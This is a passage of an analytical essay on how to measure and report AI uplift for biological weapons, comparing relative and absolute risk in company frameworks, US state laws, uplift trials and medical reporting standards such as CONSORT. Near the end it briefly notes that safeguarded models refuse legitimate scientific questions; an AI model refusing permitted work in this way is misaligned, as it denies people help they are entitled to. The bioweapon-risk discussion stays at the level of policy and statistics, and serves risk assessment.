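With the AI, the expected number of deaths is about 11,000. Almost 95% of each total comes from the last term, the epidemic that kills 10 million people, so readers who doubt that scenario can see how much of the estimate depends on it.

Regulators can also use the curve to treat large disasters as disproportionately bad. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites sets a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill at least 10 people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100. The maximum is 100 times lower for ten times the deaths, whereas under a rule based on expected deaths it would be only ten times lower.

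Other summaries of the range of outcomes suit rare disasters less well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists value at risk, a measure from finance, among the options, and finds little research that applies such measures to advanced AI. Value at risk is the level that losses stay at or below in a given share of years, often 95%. In Righetti's model, at least 95% of years have no such epidemic with or without the AI, so the value at risk is zero deaths in both cases and doesn't show the uplift. At 99.5%, it would be zero without the AI and more than 10,000 deaths with it.

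An F-N curve requires more estimates than a single expected death toll, and both depend on the same few historical disasters and expert guesses for the largest events. An analyst who has no basis for estimating the chance of a 10-million-death epidemic can stop the curve before that point, but calculating an expected death toll requires some figure for that chance, even if it is zero.

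## Which measures company thresholds and laws use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. To define dangerous help with biological weapons, the frameworks mostly describe the people the model would help, and some also name the tools those people would otherwise use. None uses a ratio or a number of percentage points. US state laws instead use a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage, without attaching a probability.

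### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, where "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do without the model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

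| Company | Size of the uplift | People helped | Compared with | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" | People with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2023 | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" assistance | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
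| Google DeepMind | "Additional expected harm" | Actors with low to medium resources | Not named in the threshold | "Severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to an absolute measure, because additional expected harm is a difference between two averages. Applying it literally requires an estimate of how many people would attack and how many would die. "Significantly" and "meaningful" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase, so two readers could apply the same rule to a rise from 2% to 6% and reach opposite conclusions.

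The same Anthropic policy does use a multiple in its threshold for AI research. One sign that a model has crossed this threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one. Anthropic can use its own records of past progress as a baseline. It has no such records for people who try to make weapons, which may be why the weapons thresholds are vaguer.

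Anthropic's higher threshold, which is more specific than its lower one, is for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It depends on whether the team could manage without the specialist, so it needs neither a ratio nor a difference.

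That wording can lead to a different decision from one based on the amount of uplift. In February 2026, Anthropic still described its higher threshold as the ability to "substantially uplift" state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, although it thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The decision might have been harder still under the February wording, though a well-resourced attacker isn't necessarily a state programme.

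The tests have changed along with the wording. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic describes an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. Every team had AI, so the exercise can't measure uplift, which requires a success rate without AI for comparison. It tests whether AI can replace a specialist, which is closer to the policy's wording, but five teams is a very small sample.

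Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this decision depends heavily on tests run by people. Such tests can find weaknesses that an automated score would miss, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

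"Absolute" also has a second meaning in these policies. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" for all the risk that remains after its safeguards, and "marginal risk" for what its models add when other companies' models are already available. The two terms differ in their baseline, and a marginal risk can be stated as either a ratio or a difference. If three companies release equally helpful models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, even if the three together have made attacks much more likely. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that marginal risk is small.

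### The multiples in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's policy contains no multiple for weapons, but in 2025 the company used multiples to interpret its trials. The table shows what result would have counted as a warning sign in each trial, and the actual result.

| Model and date | Level that would cause concern | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Fivefold uplift or more; 2.8-fold or less was acceptable | 2.53-fold |
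| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | More than twofold uplift, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | 1.97-fold; 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 failures |

In the Opus 4 trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic attributes its two limits to a "threat analysis" that the system card doesn't include. It adds that written plans are a much weaker guide to the real world than the limits assume, but that it used similar limits anyway to be cautious. It also says that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. Readers therefore can't tell what chance of an attack, or how many expected deaths, a fivefold gain in marks was supposed to represent.

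The card also gives an alternative to the fivefold limit, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, reaching it was impossible, as a fivefold gain was, because the control group scored more than 20%. If it means a score of 80% with AI, the group using AI could have reached it by scoring 3.2 times as high as the control group.

The result of 2.53 was below 2.8, so by the stated rule the risk was acceptable. Anthropic still applied stricter safeguards because it decided the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional". Applying them seems sensible given how uncertain the ratio was, but it means Anthropic did not base its decision on the ratio alone.

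The Opus 4.5 result was even closer to its threshold. People with the model averaged 66.8% of the marks, and the published ratio implies that the control group averaged about 34%. If the AI group had averaged one percentage point more, the uplift would have been more than twofold. In the next model's card, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 group's average as 61%, without explaining the change. The 5.8-point revision is nearly six times the original gap to the threshold.

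By then the company had dropped the twofold limit for this trial and lowered the limit on critical failures, so that a model had to get people much closer to a working protocol before it caused concern. Anthropic says it made the change after further analysis and advice from experts. A good argument for the change is that a single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol. Two months later, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have been a warning sign under the 2025 limit but not under the new one.

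In another Opus 4.6 trial, on creative biology, people with AI scored about twice as high as the control group. This time a twofold gain was not enough, because Anthropic had decided in advance to look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The second condition is absolute, and experts did not broadly judge any plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed.

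The list of weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 includes no planning trial with a control group and no result expressed as a multiple. Anthropic relies mainly on automated tests and on experts who rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes the lower threshold, and treats the model as if it does. Since it applies the safeguards anyway, it has less need to measure exactly how much the model helps novices. Others might still want that measurement, for example to judge what would happen if somebody stole the model.

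### Laws that count deaths

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is one way a model could contribute. The definition excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so it contains a rough baseline. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

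New York legislators used a higher death toll than California's law when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but gave no number for "unreasonable", just as California's law gives none for "material". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

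The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets no minimum death toll for the risks that companies must assess. For weapons, it refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could have. Companies that sign must estimate the probability of harm, which the state laws leave vague, and its severity, but they may do so in words, scores or numbers. The code doesn't set an acceptable probability. Companies choose their own limits, which must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do.

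The state laws set much lower thresholds for a catastrophe than the companies do. In late 2025, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in one incident, and OpenAI's framework defines severe harm similarly. California's thresholds are at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for damage. The general definition in Anthropic's current policy has no figure and refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The company covers the legal definitions in a separate compliance framework.

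For weapons, however, Anthropic describes the same capability threshold under both documents. Although the law refers to 50 deaths, the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. This is understandable, since a company can test a model's abilities but can't test whether 50 people will die.

Righetti's model and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys don't fill this gap either, because they cover only much larger disasters. A poisoning that killed 60 people would meet California's definition, but none of them would include it.

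### Two invented cases

Suppose a company must add safeguards if AI makes novices at least five times as likely to produce a weapon. Novices make one serious attempt every ten years, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 6 in 100,000 chance with it. The sixfold increase triggers the rule, but the yearly chance of a successful attack has risen only from 1 in a million to 6 in a million.

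Suppose skilled people also make one serious attempt every ten years, and another model raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%. This 1.5-fold increase would not trigger a fivefold rule. The yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from 1% to 1.5%, and that increase of 0.5 percentage points is 1,000 times as large as the one that triggered the rule.

Supporters of a multiple could reply that the company can at least measure it. A company would find it harder to tell whether its model crosses a threshold stated in deaths. For example, a law might require safeguards if a model adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, which is already more precise than California's definition. Suppose that in a trial, 5% of volunteers complete the task without AI and 15% with it.

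The trial result can't show whether the model breaks this limit. One analyst assumes that people like the volunteers make one attempt a year and that one successful attempt in ten kills more than 50 people. The model then adds

1 × 10% × 10% = 1 percentage point a year,

which is ten times the limit. Another analyst assumes one attempt per century and that one success in a hundred is that deadly. By the same calculation, the model adds 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of the limit. They agree about everything the trial measured, and a larger trial would not settle their disagreement.

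### Limits on the risk itself

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first set risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. Companies would then use these to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. The paper's example of a risk threshold is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule fixes the outcome, the scale and the size of the acceptable change.

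Here is how that could work with invented numbers. Society decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts expect one serious attempt every ten years and think half of the successful ones would be that deadly. The largest acceptable gain in the success rate is then

0.1 points ÷ (0.1 attempts a year × 0.5) = 2 percentage points.

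The result is a difference, like the 10-point gain in Righetti's main scenario. To turn it into a multiple, the analysts would need to know what share of attackers would succeed without AI. A gain of 2 points is a threefold increase if that share is 1%, but a 1.1-fold increase if it is 20%. A company that applied one multiple to both groups would be too strict with one or too lenient with the other.

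The main argument for starting with risk is that it justifies the capability threshold. Without that justification, it is hard to say why a company should act at a twofold gain rather than a fourfold one. Starting with risk also lets regulators compare AI with other dangers, much as the Dutch guideline for industrial sites sets one limit for many kinds of accident. Koessler and colleagues think regulators rather than companies should eventually set the limits, since the public bears most of the risk.

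Critics can object that the estimates are too weak for this. The acceptable gain in the example is 2 percentage points if attempts happen once a decade, but it would be 0.2 if they happened once a year and 20 if they happened once a century. Real estimates vary at least this much, as the middle half of the forecasts in the institute's 2026 survey covered a 200-fold range. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its own staff debated the size of the risk and whether they could estimate it meaningfully. A company that wanted to release a model could also choose assumptions that allowed the release.

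Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is hard to estimate reliably, so for now they don't want companies to base decisions directly on risk estimates. That answers only part of the objection, because a capability threshold derived from a poor estimate is also poor. Testing can be difficult too. To measure a gain to within 2 percentage points when about 6% of people succeed, a trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group, whereas the eight-week laboratory trial had 153 in total.

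Even a company that avoids estimating risk has to set a capability threshold, and its choice implies some view of how many people would attack and how much harm they would do. The fivefold and 2.8-fold limits for Claude Opus 4 apparently came from an analysis of this sort. If Anthropic had published its assumptions with the limits, biologists and security officials could have challenged any they thought were wrong.

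## Reporting absolute and relative figures together

Medical journals dealt with selective figures long before AI companies did, mainly by asking researchers to report both absolute and relative figures. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, item 26 of the latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), calls for "presentation of both absolute and relative effect size", together with each group's result and a measure of precision such as a 95% interval. Uplift trials can follow the same rules, and Hong and colleagues state that their laboratory trial meets the 2025 guidelines.

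### CONSORT and GRADE

The checklist's companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives two reasons for item 26. People tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure, and the absolute figure is harder than the relative one to apply to groups with a different baseline.

The guide's example table comes from a trial that compared early with delayed treatment in newborn babies. In the early group, 31.9% of babies (429 of 1,344) died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of delivery, compared with 38.2% (514 of 1,346) in the delayed group. The table's single row also gives the risk ratio, 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93), and the risk difference, −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7).

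The medical guideline group GRADE has a similar rule for summaries of several trials. According to Alonso-Coello and colleagues, it suggests reporting the best estimate of the relative effect, the absolute risk in each group, and the difference between those risks with its interval, for harms as well as benefits. Reviewers calculate the absolute figures by applying the relative effect to a stated baseline. If 100 in 1,000 babies had the bad outcome under delayed treatment, a ratio of 0.84 would mean 84 in 1,000 under early treatment, or 16 fewer (interval 7 to 25).

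Nobody has tested whether ratios for laboratory skills carry over from one baseline to another, so a report on an uplift trial should start with the success rates the trial measured and label anything calculated for other baselines as an assumption.

The CONSORT guide also advises against calculating a trial's statistical power from its results, because this can mislead readers. Hong and colleagues come close to doing this when they calculate their chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. But they combine the success rate they observed without AI with a hypothetical effect, which is easier to defend than using the observed effect.

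### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box to put the numbers for a drug's benefits and harms in one short table. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, uses the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as an example. Its box shows that the two main trials together found no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives numbers for serious harms such as brain swelling.

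Schwartz and Woloshin's team published two randomised trials of the facts box in 2009, with 231 and 219 adults according to The Doctor Will See You Now. Participants saw printed advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual brief summary (the control group) or a facts box. Dartmouth Medicine reports that in the first trial, 70% of the facts box group and 8% of the control group recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective than the other. In the second trial, 72% of the facts box group and 9% of the control group correctly identified how much a statin lowered the risk of a heart attack, and 65% of the control group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

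These very large gaps don't show that a table is a better format than a sentence. Most studies of such boxes compared them with material that had different content, as Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) point out in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. They gave 2,305 UK adults the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccination, either in a table or in plain text. People who saw the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and those who read the text answered 69.7% correctly. About six weeks later, the two groups remembered almost equally little (29.8% and 27.7%).

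The gap was about 60 percentage points in the 2009 trials and 10 in this one. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving people the numbers at all. An uplift report can probably get most of that benefit by stating both success rates in a plain sentence.

The table in Brick's trial did not push people towards either choice. About 63% of those who saw it would recommend the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% of those who read the text. Of the 1,519 people who left comments, about 8% wrote about the sample size, and many of them thought that "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people, when the underlying reviews had covered far more. In an uplift trial, readers who made this mistake would usually overestimate the sample size, because "55 in 100" can describe a group of 76.

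### How often researchers leave the absolute figure out

CONSORT recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects, but most medical trial reports don't. Rombach, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, examined 200 trial reports from January 2019, of which 198 included a statistical analysis. Only 9% of those gave both a relative and an absolute effect. Another 28% gave only a relative effect, 17% gave only an absolute one, and 38% gave a P value but no effect size. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that 8% to 20% of trials gave both measures across several reviews.

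Abstracts, which many people read instead of the paper, are worse. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68% of the abstracts left out the absolute risks. About half of those articles didn't give the absolute risks anywhere.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it. Most statistical methods produce either an absolute or a relative effect, so researchers who want both often run a second analysis, which gives them another chance to find a spurious result or pick a flattering one. Rombach and colleagues argue that reporting the event rate in each group plus either measure may be enough.

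This objection is weak for a simple uplift trial. The ratio and the difference come from the same four counts (successes and failures in each group), so reporting both doesn't require a second test. The objection matters more when researchers adjust their results statistically, as Zhang's team did. In that case, they can report the unadjusted counts next to the adjusted effect.

### Is a selective format dishonest?

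A report can be one-sided even if every figure in it is accurate. In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) borrow a definition of honesty under which an honest person reliably does not intentionally distort the facts as they see them. They place a category called "non-honest" between honesty and dishonesty, which includes people who don't try to distort the facts but don't take care to avoid it either. Giving relative figures without absolute ones is one of the practices they say may be non-honest. One of their examples is the claim that breast screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%, when the absolute change is one fewer death per 1,000 women.

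Another practice on their list is mismatched reporting, which means giving benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. A US task force wrote that a bowel cancer screening test reduced the risk of death by 59%, and that it perforated the bowel about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. An AI company could do the same by announcing that a model makes drug researchers three times as productive and adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. A campaign group could do the reverse. Brown and de Barra also object to quoting the top of a range. For example, "AI raised success by up to 62%" would be an accurate but slanted summary of the cell culture result below.

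The argument for reporting both figures is weaker when a writer has a good reason to leave out the baseline, such as secrecy. Even then, the writer can tell readers that a baseline exists and has been withheld.

Reporting only the absolute figure can also mislead, and medical guidance does little to prevent this. The CONSORT guide notes that a large relative risk may not matter much for public health when the outcome is rare. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the invented example of a subsidy that raises the share of people who get a malaria test from 0.01% to 0.02%. The rate doubles, but the gain of 0.01 percentage points may not justify the cost.

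This reasoning works because each event involves one person. Among a million people, the subsidy would lead to 100 more tests. But if AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people from 0.01% to 0.02%, the same 0.01-point increase would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A reader who saw only "0.01 percentage points" could dismiss the increase.

Adding the ratio doesn't fully solve this, because "doubled" also leaves out the death toll. A small probability of a catastrophe needs to be reported with the size of the catastrophe. But an official can see from the ratio that half of the total risk now comes from the AI, and that a perfect safeguard could remove that half.

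### A one-page table for an uplift trial

The table below applies these ideas to the cell culture result from Hong and colleagues' trial. The last row comes from Righetti's model of bioterrorism.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Cell culture: growing human cells in a laboratory |
| Who took part | 153 adults from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques |
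| AI group | Internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 (June to August 2025), without safety classifiers |
| Control group | Internet only |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Success without AI | 42 of 76 people (about 55 in 100) |
| Success with AI | 53 of 77 people (about 69 in 100) |
| Absolute difference | +13.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 28.1) |
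| Relative difference | 1.25 times the success rate (95% interval 0.97 to 1.62) |
| Test against chance | P = 0.059 (one-sided) |
| Main outcome of the trial | All three central tasks: 5 of 76 people without AI, 4 of 77 with it |
| Not measured | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks into one project, making a dangerous virus, willingness to attack |
| Yearly chance of an attack that starts an epidemic | **A model's output, not a finding of this trial:** 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with an imagined future AI that makes science graduates 10 percentage points more likely to produce influenza virus |

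The counts show how many people the result is based on, which "55 in 100" doesn't. They also give a more accurate difference, 13.6 percentage points, than the 13.5 obtained by subtracting the rounded percentages.

The P value means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would appear in about 6% of such trials. It does not mean there is a 6% chance that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect worse performance with AI, would give a P value of about 0.1.

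The table includes the main outcome because reporting only cell culture, which had the largest percentage-point gain of the five tasks, would be selective, even with both measures and both intervals. The CONSORT guide calls for results on every planned outcome.

The row on who took part may also need to include reasoning scores. The 127 participants who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. People who scored higher were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a lower-scoring group might have had a lower baseline.

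The last row is the riskiest one to include, because a reader could see that 13.6 is more than 10 and conclude that the trial has confirmed the model's scenario. But growing cells is only one part of producing a virus, and the gain in the trial's virus task was only 6.3 points. Leaving the row out would force readers who care about attacks to make their own guess. If no model fits the trial well, "no estimate" is a better entry than a number from a poorly matched model.

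The plain-language summary from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, gives both groups' success rates on every task, which is more than most medical abstracts do. For the main outcome it reports 5% with AI and 7% without, then adds that uplift for the average novice probably lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range closely matches the one from the statistical model the researchers fitted after seeing the results, and is much narrower than the interval calculated directly from the two success rates. Readers would naturally assume that the range and the rates came from the same calculation, so a label would help here too.

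### Which figures each decision needs

Comparing two models on one test requires the success rate with each model and an uncertainty interval for the difference between them. If both models share a control group, every measure ranks them the same way. If they were tested in separate trials, a reader who has only the two ratios can't tell whether the ratios differ because of the models or because of the control groups.

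Companies deciding whether to add safeguards need to set a level of success that would trigger action and name the task it applies to. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, someone who helped run the laboratory trial gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. A 15-point gain would more than triple the success rate for the three central tasks, where 6.6% succeeded without AI. For cell culture, it would raise the rate by about a quarter, and the observed gain was already close to 15 points. The trial's interval rules out a 15-point gain with mid-2025 models on the central tasks, but not on cell culture.

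The post also separates when a company should start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, since developing them can take months. A lower trigger for starting development would make sense. Without an absolute figure, a company could react to a large relative increase that amounts to a tiny absolute change. It also needs an estimate of how many people would try in order to tell how much a given gain in task success adds to the risk of an attack.

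Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how many expected deaths it would prevent, which is usually fewer than the AI adds. A safeguard that halves the added risk prevents 50 expected deaths a year if the AI adds 100, and 0.05 if it adds 0.1. At $8.75 million per death, that reduction is worth about $440 million a year in the first case and about $440,000 in the second, so the relative figure alone isn't enough to judge the safeguard.

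Reports should also give the drawbacks of safeguards in absolute terms. The METR post mentions one such drawback, that models refuse legitimate scientific questions. If these refusals rise from 1 in 10,000 questions to 10 in 10,000, "ten times as many refusals" would make the safeguard look far worse than "9 more in 10,000" would.

**Briefing a minister.** A minister has to compare this risk with others and may remember only one or two numbers. The briefing therefore needs the chance with and without AI on a common base, the likely death toll, and the source of the estimate. With Righetti's figures, it could read:

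"Out of 10,000 possible versions of next year, one researcher's model predicts a deliberate epidemic in 15 without the AI and in 105 with it, seven times as many. Each of these epidemics would probably kill millions. Outside reviewers estimated 10 and 60. All of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more."

The figure of 105 in 10,000 could seem too small to matter without the ratio, but the minister couldn't use the ratio alone to compare the risk with that of a natural pandemic. The laboratory result can go in an annex, because a minister who hears "1.25 times" and "seven times" together may think they describe the same thing.

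### What has and hasn't been tested

Experiments support some of this advice. Randomised trials with patients and the public show that people understand numbers better in a clear table, and many experiments show that relative figures presented alone are more persuasive. But even in medicine, the evidence on fact boxes is fairly thin. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a health information guideline whose panel found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation.

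The advice to print both measures rests on consensus, though the reasons given for it draw on experiments. Hopewell's group revised the checklist through an online survey that began with 317 participants, followed by a meeting of 30 experts. The boxes in Brick's trial showed counts out of 100 or 1,000, so it supports printing the rates side by side. It can't show whether adding a ratio helps readers or just gives them a more dramatic number to remember.

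Applying any of this to AI and weapons means extrapolating from medicine. Brick and colleagues write that there isn't yet enough evidence for confident advice on how to present policy options. The label on the attack probability, the inclusion of the death toll and the match between measures and decisions all rest on reasoning. Researchers could test the table cheaply by randomly giving officials either the table or an ordinary press summary, then asking them how many more people in 100 succeeded with AI and whether the trial had measured the chance of an attack.
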